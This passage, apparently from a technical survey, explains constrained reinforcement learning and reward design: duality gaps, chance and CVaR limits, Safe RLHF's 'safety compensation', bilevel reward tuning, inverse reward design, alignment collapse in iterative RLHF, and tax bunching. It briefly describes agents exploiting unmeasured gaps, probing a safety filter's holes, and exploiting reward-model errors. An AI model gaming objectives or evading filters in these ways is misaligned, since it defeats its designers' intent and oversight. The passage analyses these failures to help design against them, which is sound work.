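Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the mixture matters more. From a base, a robot must go to one of two regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It should spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise be at the base as much as possible. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem exactly, with a third of the time in each place. The requirements could be replaced with a reward for time in each region. If time at the base is worth 1 and both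 regions are worth less, the robot spends half its time at the base, leaving at most one region with its required third. If one region is worth more than 1 and more than the other, the robot stays there forever. If all three are worth 1, every policy earns the same reward.

### Zero duality gap

This seems to conflict with a well-known theorem from Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. For each weight w, take the best score an agent can reach on

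reward − w · (cost − d).

The second term never lowers the score of a policy that keeps to the limit, so this best score is an upper bound on the constrained optimum. In the two-action case, the bound is 6.8 at w = 4, 5.2 at w = 6 and 5.6 at w = 8. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and the constrained optimum. Here both are 5.2, so the gap is 0.

Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is always 0 if the rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). This isn't obvious, because the problem isn't convex in the policy. The proof uses visit frequencies:

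1. Take two different limits and the best policy for each.
2. Average the visit frequencies of the two policies. The set of achievable frequencies is convex, so some third policy has exactly these averages.
3. Reward and cost are linear in the frequencies, so the third policy's reward and cost are also the averages of the other two.
4. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the limit. Together with Slater's condition, this closes the gap.

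The result holds approximately when a neural network represents the policy, provided that the network can match any policy closely enough. Small errors in the match matter more when later steps count for more. For example, if the network's action probabilities are off by a total of 0.001 in each state, and each step counts 99 percent as much as the one before, the visit frequencies can be off by 0.1.

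The theorem shows that the right weight gives the right score, but not that it gives the right policy. Every constrained optimum maximizes the score at the best weight, but many other policies may too. In the two-action case, every policy does. In 2019, Paternain and colleagues concluded that algorithms that adjust the weights during learning converge to the optimal solution. In 2021, the same four researchers used the robot to show that such methods do not, in general, converge to an optimal policy.

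Their remedy is to keep adjusting the weight while the agent is running. After each step the weight changes by the cost minus the limit, and the agent acts optimally for the current weight. In the two-action case, starting from a weight of 0, the agent takes eight risks in a row before the weight passes 6. From then on it takes about one risk for every four safe actions, and its average cost after 1,000 steps is below 0.207. The weight tracks how far the agent is over its limit. The designer can't freeze the weight and keep this behavior, because the policy the agent follows at any single step is either to always take the risk or to never take it.

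In a larger test, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues required an agent to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. Methods that adjust the policy gradually along with the weight react more slowly. In the three-place problem, the policy switched about 8,000 rounds after the weight crossed the critical value, and the temporary violation grew in the meantime.

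Szepesvári compares the problem to rock-paper-scissors, with the agent as one player and the weight as the other. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy does equally well, but only random play is safe if the opponent can respond. He suggests updating the weight much faster than the policy, the opposite of what most papers do. In his one-state simulation, the policy then settled on the right mixture, but it kept swinging between the extremes when it was updated faster than the weight. He had not seen a full proof that his approach works.

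### Can one reward express every goal?

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis looks limiting for problems with constraints on expected totals. Skalse and Abate's theorem, which covers whole rankings of policies, supports the same conclusion. Szepesvári still recommends research on single-reward problems because their methods can also improve the policy in a constrained problem, as long as a faster inner loop keeps readjusting the weight.

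Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) prove in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a single reward can represent a set of preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences carry over when an extra step is added at the start. Constrained problems break one of the standard four, *independence*, which says that if A is better than B, then a lottery between A and some third option C is better than the same lottery between B and C.

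In the two-action case, mixing two policies with the same third policy can reverse the preference between them. Always playing safe is better than always taking the risk, because always taking the risk violates the limit. Suppose each policy is now followed only 20 percent of the time, with safe play the other 80 percent. The first mixture is still always safe and earns 4. The second takes the risk 20 percent of the time, meets the limit and earns 5.2, so it is now the better of the two.

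Whether this counts against the hypothesis or against constraints depends on the purpose of the limit. If each unit of cost does the same harm, a fixed weight on cost describes the designer's values better than the limit does, and reversing the preference is a mistake. The average matters in itself if, for example, the cost is waste and a lake can absorb 0.2 units a day without damage. Even then, a designer could add the lake's pollution level to the state and use an ordinary reward for keeping it low. Limits on averages may often stand in for something missing from the model. Adding the missing variable to the state works less well when the limit is on the average over separate runs, because no single run contains a record of the others.

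*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) confirms that a fixed reward can't express a broad class of goals, including constrained problems. But it recasts these goals as a game in which an opponent keeps changing the reward, and a single reward is enough at each moment of the game.

### Three limits and three policies

All the constraints so far apply to an expected cost, which can hide a disaster. Let X be the total cost of one run. Designers commonly limit it in three ways:

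- An *expectation constraint* requires the mean of X to be at most d.
- A *chance constraint* requires the probability that X exceeds some threshold t to be at most δ.
- A *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) constraint requires the mean of X over the worst runs, for instance the worst 5 percent, to be at most d.

The table shows whether each of three policies meets three constraints: a mean of at most 1, at most a 2 percent chance of exceeding 2, and a mean of at most 10 over the worst 5 percent of runs.

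| Policy | Mean cost | Probability of exceeding 2 | Mean of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always costs 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Costs 100 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1% | **20** |
| Costs 4 with probability 0.05, otherwise 0 | 0.2 | **5%** | 4 |

Bold marks a failure. The second policy fails only the third test. Its worst 5 percent of runs consist of 1 percent of all runs that cost 100 and 4 percent that cost nothing, for an average of 20. The third policy fails only the chance constraint, although it has the lowest mean cost. A designer who used the chance constraint alone would accept the second policy, which has disasters, and reject the third, which has minor accidents.

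### What an optimizer does with the rest

An optimizer exploits whatever a constraint doesn't measure. Suppose it can choose any cost from 0 to 100 in each run and earns 1 point of reward per unit of cost.

| Limit | What the optimizer chooses | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean at most 1 | Any pattern with a mean of 1 | 1 |
| At most 2% of runs above 2 | 2 in 98% of runs, 100 in the others | 3.96 |
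| Worst 5% average at most 10 | 10 in every run | 10 |

The expectation constraint treats a steady cost of 1 the same as a cost of 100 in one run out of a hundred. If large costs brought even slightly more reward per unit, the optimizer would choose the rare large cost. The chance constraint limits how often the cost exceeds a threshold but not by how much, so it does nothing to limit the cost of a run that will exceed the threshold anyway. The CVaR limit controls severity in the tail but allows a cost of 10 in every ordinary run, ten times the average that the expectation constraint allows.

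Using all three limits together helps, but a policy that incurs a cost of 100 in 0.5 percent of runs and none otherwise still passes. Its mean cost is 0.5, it exceeds the threshold in 0.5 percent of runs, and its cost averages exactly 10 over the worst 5 percent. Only a *worst-case constraint*, which limits the cost of every possible run, rules it out. This is the hard constraint of earlier sections, and if every action carries some risk, there may be no policy that satisfies it. Szepesvári mentions one classical way to enforce such limits, a safety filter that replaces unacceptable actions before they take effect. The agent then learns in an environment that includes the filter, so it has an incentive to find the filter's gaps.

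Rare disasters are also easy to miss in testing. A designer who runs the second policy 100 times has a 37 percent chance of seeing no disaster, and would then estimate all three measures as 0.

### Computing with probabilities and tails

Expectation constraints lead to linear programs, but chance constraints are usually harder. Suppose half the tenants in a building are comfortable at 19 degrees or below and the other half at 23 or above. A rule that at least half of them must be comfortable permits 18 and 24 but not 21. Each tenant accepts a single unbroken range of temperatures, but the set the rule permits has a gap between 19 and 23. Laguel, Malick and Van Ackooij (2021), in *Chance constrained problems*, point out that this can happen even when the objective and every underlying constraint are convex. With 1,000 sampled scenarios and a 2 percent limit on violations, an optimizer has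 to choose which 20 scenarios may violate the constraint, and there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose them.

CVaR is easier because it is the lowest value, over all numbers η, of

η + E[max(X − η, 0)] / α,

where E is the expected value and α is the share of worst runs, here 0.05. For the policy with the disasters, the minimum is at η = 0 and equals 1/0.05, or 20. The formula is convex, so an optimizer can choose η along with everything else. Designers can also use CVaR as a cautious substitute for a chance constraint. If the worst 5 percent of runs average at most 2, then at most 5 percent of runs can exceed 2. The converse fails, so the substitute rejects some acceptable policies.

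Laguel and colleagues use the same formula to enforce chance constraints exactly, with two penalties. One keeps an estimated threshold equal to the true one, provided its weight is large enough relative to the other's. With a 2 percent allowance for violations, their bound on that ratio is 20 for 1,000 scenarios and 2,000 for 100,000. Using more scenarios therefore calls for a heavier penalty, and large weights cause numerical problems.

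A limit on probabilities or tails can also allow a plan at the start of a run and forbid it partway through. Suppose the average damage in the worst half of runs may be at most 10. Each run starts with a coin toss. After heads, the damage is 8 whatever the agent does. After tails, the agent can take a gamble that causes damage of 12 or 0 with equal probability. Before the toss, the plan to gamble after tails just meets the limit, because the worst half of runs consists of equal numbers with damage 12 and 8. After tails, the worst half of the remaining possibilities has damage 12, so the same limit forbids the gamble. Decision theorists call this *time inconsistency*.

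A plan can also meet the limit on each branch but exceed it overall. Suppose heads leads to a certain cost of 10, and tails to a cost of 50 with probability 0.1 and no cost otherwise. The average cost over the worst half of outcomes is 10 on each branch but 14 across both. A designer therefore has to specify when the limit applies, because the same limit applied at different times will permit different behavior.

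When a limit applies to the expected cost of a whole run, Altman's theory shows that a policy needs to depend only on the current state. For limits on probabilities or worst cases, the agent must also track the cost so far, so engineers add it to the state. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a 2024 method of this kind by Jiang and colleagues. The agent incurs no penalty while it stays within its budget. The step that exceeds the budget is penalized for all the cost accumulated so far, and each later step is penalized for its own cost. If the budget is 10 and the agent has used 9.9, a step that costs 0.1 carries no penalty, but one that costs 0.2 carries a penalty on 10.1 units. The paper describes this method as more principled than an earlier one but notes that the jump in the penalty makes the value of each state harder to learn.

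Guarantees for learning agents often concern totals as well. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds the cumulative violation over many rounds of training and states that this does not ensure safety in any single round. The zero-duality-gap theorem also depends on knowing how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the designer knows only a range for one transition probability and wants the limit to hold across that range. The duality gap is then positive unless the range shrinks to a single value. Adjusting a penalty weight can therefore give the wrong value for the best achievable reward, which is a separate problem from choosing a policy.

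### Language models trained under a limit

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023, applies this framework to language models. People judge the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers separately, and developers train a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. Harmful answers have positive costs and harmless ones have negative costs. Training maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below 0, and the weight on cost rises when the average cost exceeds that limit.

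A limit on average cost lets safe answers offset unsafe ones. Suppose the limit is zero, and 90 percent of a model's answers have a cost of −1 while 10 percent have a cost of 5. The average is −0.4, so the model passes even though one answer in ten is harmful. At these costs, up to one in six could be harmful. If the model made its harmless answers extremely cautious, with a cost of −3, it could give harmful answers 37.5 percent of the time. The limit then encourages the same model to give both needless refusals and harmful answers. Szepesvári's agent similarly offset its violations with a surplus from other runs.

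Peng and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation and propose *rectified policy optimization* to prevent it. Their method penalizes only the positive part of each prompt's cost, so a very safe answer to one prompt can't offset an unsafe answer to another. In the example, the average rectified cost stays at 0.5 no matter how cautious the harmless answers are. The method applies the kinked penalty to each prompt instead of to the average.

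A limit on the share of harmful answers is a chance constraint that can easily be written as a limit on an average. If harmful answers score 1 and all others 0, the average score is the probability of a harmful answer. Like other chance constraints, this one ignores how severe the harm is, because an answer that is mildly rude and one that helps someone build a weapon both score 1.

The finding that no weight selects the mixture matters less for language models, because training normally penalizes drift from the original model. Suppose the original model chose the risky and safe actions with equal probability, and the penalty is 1 point per unit of drift. The odds of the risky action are then e^(6 − w), where w is the weight, and a weight of 7.39 produces the 20 percent mixture. As the penalty on drift gets weaker, the range of weights that produce a noticeable mixture narrows around 6.

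Even so, a penalty weight may not have the effect its designer expects. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) extends a training method popular for language models, which compares several attempts at the same task, and tests penalties for touching lava in a small simulated environment. When the penalties were added to the reward before comparing attempts, even the smallest nonzero weight tested, 0.01, reduced lava visits almost to the minimum. The paper also tried applying the weights to the advantages instead. An advantage measures how much better one attempt did than the others. With this method, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached its goal more often.

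A likely reason for the difference is that the original method rescales each group of scores to a standard spread. Suppose four attempts all miss the goal and one of them touches lava. With a weight of 0.01, the scores are 0, 0, 0 and −0.01, which become 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73 after rescaling. A weight of 1 gives the same rescaled scores. A developer who sets a target rate of lava visits and adjusts the weight until the measured rate meets it doesn't need to know what the weight means.

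## Choosing rewards and penalties against an agent's best response

A developer who adjusts a weight until the measured behavior looks right is solving a problem with two levels by trial and error. On the lower level, the agent maximizes the objective it receives. On the upper level, the designer picks the objective and judges it by the outcome that the agent then chooses. Write p for everything the designer controls, such as weights, floors and caps. The agent's *best response* s(p) is the permitted outcome with the highest proxy score, and the designer wants to

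maximize U(s(p)) over p.

This is a *bilevel problem*, an optimization whose score depends on the solution of another optimization. Governments face one when they set tax schedules.

### The best weights and the best floor

Suppose the designer of the three-attribute recommender can include clicks and quality in the objective but has no measure of well-being. An agent that maximizes ax + by, with positive weights, produces no well-being and achieves a true utility of 10(a + b)/√(a² + b²). This is highest when a = b, which leads to (7.07, 7.07, 0) and a true utility of 14.14.

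The designer could instead let the agent maximize clicks but require a minimum level of quality. The best minimum, 7.07, leads to the same outcome as the best weights.

Both score less than the starting true utility of 15, so the best available patch is worse than not deploying the agent. A designer who only compares weights with one another won't notice this. If the world had started at (4, 4, 4), with a true utility of 12, the same patch would have been an improvement.

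The designer also has to judge outcomes that nobody has seen. Suppose a short trial of equal weights starts from (5, 5, 5), and the system first spends the unused budget to reach (6.12, 6.12, 5), where true utility is 17.25. If the trial stops there, the weights look excellent, but true utility eventually falls to 14.14. To predict that fall, the designer would have to know how bad life is with no community well-being, a condition the trial never reached.

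### When the agent is indifferent

Suppose the agent maximizes x + y, but clicks and quality are each capped at c. Once both reach the cap, spending the rest of the budget on z doesn't change the agent's score. The agent can choose any z from 0 to √(100 − 2c²), so the designer's result depends on how it breaks the tie.

The *optimistic* version of a bilevel problem assumes that the agent breaks ties in the designer's favor, while the *pessimistic* version assumes the agent breaks them in the way worst for the designer. The table gives the best cap for each version and for two cases in between.

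| How the agent chooses z | Best cap | Clicks, quality, well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the designer | 5.77 | 5.77, 5.77, 5.77 | 17.32 |
| Leaves it at 5 if it can | 6.12 | 6.12, 6.12, 5 | 17.25 |
| At random | 6.67 | 6.67, 6.67, 1.67 on average | 15 on average |
| Worst for the designer | 7.07 | 7.07, 7.07, 0 | 14.14 |

No rule based only on x and y can guarantee more than 14.14. If the agent is willing to choose (x, y, z) under such a rule, then (x, y, 0) also satisfies the rule, uses less of the budget and earns the same score. In the worst case the agent picks (x, y, 0), and x + y can't exceed 14.14. The better results in the table are also fragile, because if maintaining well-being reduces the agent's payoff at all, the tie disappears and z falls to 0.

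A small extra reward can break other ties. Suppose working lowers an agent's utility by 2 and idling leaves it unchanged. A bonus of exactly 2 for working leaves the agent indifferent, so a pessimistic designer offers 2.01, which guarantees that the agent works. This is possible because the bonus can depend on whether the agent works, whereas the recommender's designer has no way to condition on z.

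### When the agent's choice jumps

The agent's best response may also change suddenly as the weights change. The earlier agent that maximizes reward + w · safety switches from policy A (10 points of reward and no safety) to policy B (no reward and 10 points of safety) as w passes 1. If people value 2 · reward + safety, the designer's result drops from 20 to 10 at that point. Most tuning methods follow the slope of the result, but the slope is 0 on both sides of the jump, so a search that starts at w = 1.5 can't detect that a lower weight would help.

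Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, replace the ideal best response with the policy that one fixed training algorithm returns, and score each design by that policy's average result. This score exists even if the agent has many best policies, but it describes only that algorithm. A stronger algorithm might return a quite different policy for the same reward.

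Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, smooth the jump by giving the agent a small bonus for randomness. If A and B are the only options and w is 1.1, the agent follows A 27 percent of the time when the bonus has a weight of 1, and almost never when the weight is 0.1. They prove that as the bonus shrinks to nothing, the agent's policy approaches a single policy, the most random of those that tie for best. At w = 1, where A and B tie, that policy chooses each half the time and is worth 15 on average to the designer, which matches neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic version.

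Halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on the number of samples by 8 if the bonus stays fixed, and by 1,024 if the bonus shrinks to 0. Both bounds are for reaching a point where the slope is 0, which need not be the best design.

### Turning two levels into one

A common way to solve bilevel problems is to let the designer choose the weights and the outcome together, subject to the constraint that no other outcome would give the agent a higher score. This constraint holds when the agent's *response gap*, its highest possible score minus its score at the chosen outcome, is 0. The designer then replaces the constraint with a penalty on the gap.

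In the running example, scale the weights so that a² + b² = 1. The agent's highest possible score is then 10, and the problem becomes

maximize x + y + z − λ · (10 − ax − by).

| Penalty weight λ | Outcome that solves the problem | True utility there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6.53, 6.53, 3.83) | 16.89 |
| 10 | (7.04, 7.04, 0.87) | 14.96 |
| 100 | (7.07, 7.07, 0.10) | 14.24 |

At every finite weight, the solution keeps some well-being that the real agent would use up, so the predicted true utility is too high. This happens because the gap grows only with the square of z when z is small, so the penalty behaves like a squared shortfall, which is never exact. Zeng and colleagues note that their penalty has the same defect, and they increase its weight steadily during training.

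Their method trains one copy of the agent to maximize the reward alone and another to maximize the reward plus a small share of the designer's objective. The designer uses differences in the copies' behavior to determine which parts of the reward to change. In *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Zheng, King and Lu (2026) extend the penalty approach to cases where two competing agents respond to the design.

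A different penalty can be exact. Wang (2026) explains in *Introduction to Exact Penalization for Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints* that such problems often need a penalty on a fractional power of the violation, and the square root works in the running example. For small z the gap is about z²/20, so its square root is about z/4.47, and any weight of at least 4.47 cancels the benefit of assuming a positive z. The solution is then exactly (7.07, 7.07, 0).

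The general theory usually doesn't specify which power to use. Wang also warns that a search may stop at a local optimum that violates the original constraint. In this setting, such an optimum would be an outcome the agent would never choose, so a designer should always let the agent respond to the finished design before trusting the predicted score.

### When the environment changes

Zeng and colleagues look for the best reward a designer can give an agent in one fixed environment, meaning the designer can't change how the environment responds to the agent's actions. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same setup.

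In the running example, equal weights and a quality floor of 7.07 lead to the same outcome, so no test in the original environment can distinguish them, but their outcomes can differ in a new environment. Suppose that quality uses more of the budget after deployment, so the constraint becomes x² + 2y² + z² ≤ 100. With equal weights, the agent ends at (8.16, 4.08, 0), with a true utility of 12.25. With the floor, quality alone uses up the whole budget, and the agent ends at (0, 7.07, 0), with a true utility of 7.07. The weights carry over because they reflect how people value clicks against quality, whereas the floor was set to a level of quality that was feasible under the old budget.

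### Reading a reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should treat the reward it receives as evidence of what the designer wants, to be read in light of the environment the designer had in mind. The agent assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well there. If the true reward is r\*, the probability that the designer writes down a proxy r is proportional to

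e^(β · V).

V is the average true reward that an agent maximizing r would earn in the design environment, and β measures the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward given the proxy.

In the experiments, a designer programs a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer forgets that lava exists, and the design environment contains none. The robot would behave the same way in that environment whatever value the designer gave lava, so the proxy reward carries no information about lava.

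A robot that knows it is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it. Suppose that reaching the target is worth 10 and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one cell of lava, and a detour takes 8 steps. If lava is equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or 20, its average value is 0. A robot that maximizes average reward then takes the direct route, which is worth 6 on average, compared with 2 for the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards. The direct route is worth −14 in the worst case, so the robot takes the detour, which is still worth 2.

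On test maps where lava covered 5 percent of the cells, robots using the method ran into lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally, even when they had 50 raw measurements per cell and no lava detector. All the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target. The robots using the method had to infer the designer's intentions from behavior planned on the classifier's labels, which made it harder to work out what they didn't know. Caution also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would avoid an unexpected pot of gold too.

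Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the worst case also depends on the point of comparison. Suppose the recommender's designer wrote x + y for a site where well-being couldn't change, and the system now considers weights of −1, 0 and 1 on z equally plausible. If it measures z from 0, any positive z might be bad, so it again ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0). If it measures z as a change from 5, any change might be bad, so it leaves z at 5 and ends at (6.12, 6.12, 5).

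The method helps much less if the designer overlooked something that was already at stake in the design environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, keeps the assumption that the proxy leads to nearly optimal behavior there. Suppose the designer could have written either x + y or x + y + z, the agent was free to reduce z, and β is 1. A designer who cares about well-being would write x + y only 4 percent of the time, since it scores 14.14 and x + y + z scores 17.32. One who doesn't care would write it 93 percent of the time. An agent that starts out undecided and receives x + y will be about 96 percent sure that well-being doesn't matter. If the designer could only have mentioned x and y, the same proxy would give the agent no evidence about z. The agent therefore needs to know which rewards the designer could have written.

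### Reward models that learn from the agent's behavior

Reinforcement learning from human feedback also has two levels. Developers often train in rounds, refitting the reward model each time to people's comparisons of the agent's latest behavior. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) object in *PARL* that this refitting treats the comparisons as fixed data, although a different reward model would have led to different behavior and so to different comparisons.

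PARL chooses the reward model that best predicts people's comparisons of behavior from an agent trained on that model. To improve the model, the method estimates how the agent's best policy changes with the model's parameters. This requires second derivatives of the agent's objective and the assumption that the best policy is unique. Chakraborty and colleagues tested PARL on simulated robots that had to walk, open doors and press buttons. Simulated teachers, who sometimes made mistakes, supplied the comparisons. PARL needed up to 63 percent fewer samples than earlier methods. Because training and evaluation used the same tasks, the results don't show how well the reward models would work in a new environment.

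An accurate reward model can still be a bad objective. Suppose the recommender has already reached (7.07, 7.07, 0), and the developers fit a model of the form ax + by to people's ratings of states where z is 0. The fitted weights are 1 and 1, and the model perfectly predicts ratings of the recommender's own behavior. The recommender stays where it is, which leaves people worse off than at the start.

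The more common mismatch is a reward model that predicts well on the data it learned from but misleads the agent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this can happen because optimization moves the agent towards cases where the model overestimates the reward. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) suggests collecting comparisons of outputs closer to those the trained system will produce.

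Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, reverse the roles, so the agent moves first and the reward model responds by retraining on the agent's outputs. Ordinary training ignores that response, so the agent exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting data can reinforce them. They call this *alignment collapse*. Their small experiments suggest that collapse is most likely when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want.

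Their remedy adds a correction for how retraining would change an output's reward. In its simplest form, the correction compares two successive versions of the reward model. If retraining lowers the reward for an answer from 5 to 4, the old model probably overestimated it, so the agent receives a penalty for answers of that kind.

Gauthier and colleagues tested two corrections on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, with a frozen copy of the model standing in for human raters. Another model then compared the resulting systems' answers to 817 questions. The version that estimates the error from successive reward models had a modest advantage over standard training, winning 242 to 201 with 374 ties. The version that consulted the simulated raters directly won 440 to 256, but it had information that standard training lacked when choosing among answers. Both corrections move the agent towards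 whatever the raters prefer, so neither would help if the raters preferred flattery.

### Paying an agent

Principal-agent reinforcement learning applies the economics of contracts to agents that learn. The designer, or *principal*, can't choose the agent's actions, so it promises payments that depend on results. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) gives the usual conditions: the agent's best response should be what the principal wants, the agent should refuse any contract it expects to lose from, and the agent never pays the principal.

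In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the principal tried 21 shares of the proceeds over 3,000 rounds of mathematics problems, with an agent trained to respond to such contracts. In one setup, the agent worked with two sizes of Llama 3.2. The principal settled on a share close to the one theory predicts. The agent did not learn during those rounds, so the result may not hold for an agent that keeps learning.

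*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent with mistaken beliefs about its environment. The principal knows the true environment and looks for the cheapest contract that makes the agent choose the right actions. The paper uses the optimistic version of the problem, in which an agent that is indifferent between actions chooses the one the principal prefers. In simulations with randomly generated environments, the principal promised more to a mistaken agent than to a well-informed one but paid less on average and did better overall.

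Suppose, for example, that effort costs the agent 0.4 and has a 10 percent chance of producing a result that is impossible without effort. The agent believes the chance is 40 percent. A prize of 1 for the result is then just enough to make the agent work, and it costs the principal only 0.1 on average. A well-informed agent would need an average payment of 0.4, so the principal saves 0.3 on average, and the mistaken agent loses the same amount.

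The principal must also estimate the agent's belief precisely. If the agent puts the chance at 39 percent, it values a prize of 1 at only 0.39 and doesn't work at all. Yılmaz and colleagues also found that small errors in the estimate could lead to large losses for the principal. Their principal started with 300 candidate beliefs and narrowed them down by watching which actions the agent chose. With three steps in each of 200 rounds, it reliably identified the right belief, but with one step per round it sometimes settled on a wrong one. When the agent's actual belief was not among the candidates, the estimates never fully settled, though the principal lost less if some candidates were close to the actual belief.

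## Bunching at tax and regulatory thresholds

In simple models, an optimizer that would score higher by going past a limit stops exactly at the limit. Tax and regulatory thresholds can be used to check whether people and firms do the same, because the thresholds are precise and governments record where people and firms fall relative to them. If the models are right, more people and firms than otherwise expected should be just on the favorable side of each threshold. Economists call this excess *bunching*.

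### Kinks and notches

*Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of this research, distinguishes *kinks*, where the slope of an agent's options changes, from *notches*, where the level jumps. Suppose a government takes 10 percent of every income up to 100,000. With a kink, it takes 12 percent of any income above that, so someone who earns 100,100 owes 10,012. With a notch, it takes 12 percent of the whole income of anyone who earns more than 100,000. The same person then owes 12,012 and would be better off earning 100,000 and owing 10,000.

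A kink acts like a penalty proportional to the violation, such as the recommender's charge for each unit of quality below 5. A notch acts like a fixed fine, since crossing the threshold by even the smallest amount triggers a large charge. A fixed fine gives agents a strong reason to avoid small violations but no extra reason to avoid large ones.

### How large the bunch should be

In the usual model, each person has an earning capacity n and chooses an income z. They value what they keep after tax, minus an effort cost of

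n/(1 + 1/e) · (z/n)^(1 + 1/e).

The *elasticity* e is roughly the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1 percent more of each extra unit they earn. At a constant tax rate t, the best choice is z = n(1 − t)^e.

Now suppose the rate rises to t′ for income above a cutoff z\*. The *marginal buncher* is the person with the highest income before the change who reduces it to the cutoff.

1. Without the kink, this person would earn z\* + Δ, so n(1 − t)^e = z\* + Δ.
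2. With the kink, z\* is exactly the best choice at the higher rate, so n(1 − t′)^e = z\*.
3. Dividing the first equation by the second gives 1 + Δ/z\* = ((1 − t)/(1 − t′))^e.
4. Everyone who would have earned between z\* and z\* + Δ now earns z\*. If h people per unit of income would have been there, the bunch contains about h · Δ people.

For people in the bunch, one more unit of income is worth earning at the lower tax rate but not at the higher one. An economist who knows the size of the bunch and h can work out Δ and then e.

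At a notch, the marginal buncher is indifferent between the cutoff and the best income above it. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) derives an equation for this case, which a computer can solve for e. The table applies both formulas to the invented tax above and shows how far above 100,000 the marginal buncher's income would have been without the threshold.

| Elasticity | Kink (12% on income above 100,000) | Notch (12% on all income) |
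|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,273 |
| 0.1 | 225 | 8,000 |
| 0.2 | 450 | 11,200 |

At an elasticity of 0.2, the notch draws people to the cutoff from about 25 times as far away as the kink does, although both raise the rate by 2 points. The notch also moves people whose elasticity is 0. Anyone who earns between 100,000 and 102,273 keeps less than the 90,000 they would keep at the cutoff, so they could work less and have more money. Kleven and Waseem call this range *strictly dominated*. Whatever their preferences, nobody who understands the tax and can freely adjust their income should be in this range, so it provides an unusually clear test of whether people meet those two conditions.

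### Measuring the excess

The formula needs the number of people who would have been near the cutoff without the threshold, which nobody can observe. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011), in *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, estimated it from Danish tax records for 1994 to 2001, which include 17.9 million yearly observations of wage earners. They looked at the cutoff for the top tax, where the share that people keep of each extra krone falls by about 30 percent. Their method has five steps:

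1. Sort people into bins 1,000 kroner wide by their distance from the cutoff, and count the people in each bin.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins within 7,500 kroner of the cutoff.
3. Subtract the curve from the actual counts in the bins left out.
4. Raise the curve above the cutoff until it accounts for the same total number of people as the data, because the bunchers came from there.
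5. Divide the excess by the average height of the curve near the cutoff.

The extra people at the cutoff would have filled 0.81 of an ordinary bin. By the formula, the marginal buncher had reduced their income by only about 810 kroner, or $135. The cutoff in 2000 was 267,600 kroner, so the elasticity is about 810 / (267,600 × ln(1/0.7)), or 0.0085, which Chetty and colleagues round to 0.01. With an elasticity of 0.5, the marginal buncher would have moved down to the cutoff from about 52,000 kroner above it.

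The bunching was small but real. The cutoff moved every year, and the bunching moved with it rather than with inflation or average wages, so it is very unlikely to be a coincidence in the shape of the income distribution.

### Who bunches and who doesn't

Earlier evidence from American tax returns was mixed. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, where this payment to low earners stops growing, but only among the self-employed. He also found bunching at the income where people start to owe income tax, but at no other kink.

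The Danish data show similar differences between groups. The next table gives the excess as a multiple of the count in an ordinary 1,000-kroner bin.

| Group and cutoff | Excess |
|---|---|
| All wage earners, top tax | 0.81 |
| Single men, top tax | 0.25 |
| Married women, top tax | 1.79 |
| Teachers, top tax | 3.54 |
| Military, top tax | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Self-employed, top tax | 18.4 |
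| All wage earners, middle tax | 0.06 |

The self-employed can move income between years or underreport it on their own, while most wage earners can reach the cutoff only by finding a job that pays the right amount. Chetty and colleagues argue that this difficulty in adjusting income explains much of the difference in bunching between the two groups.

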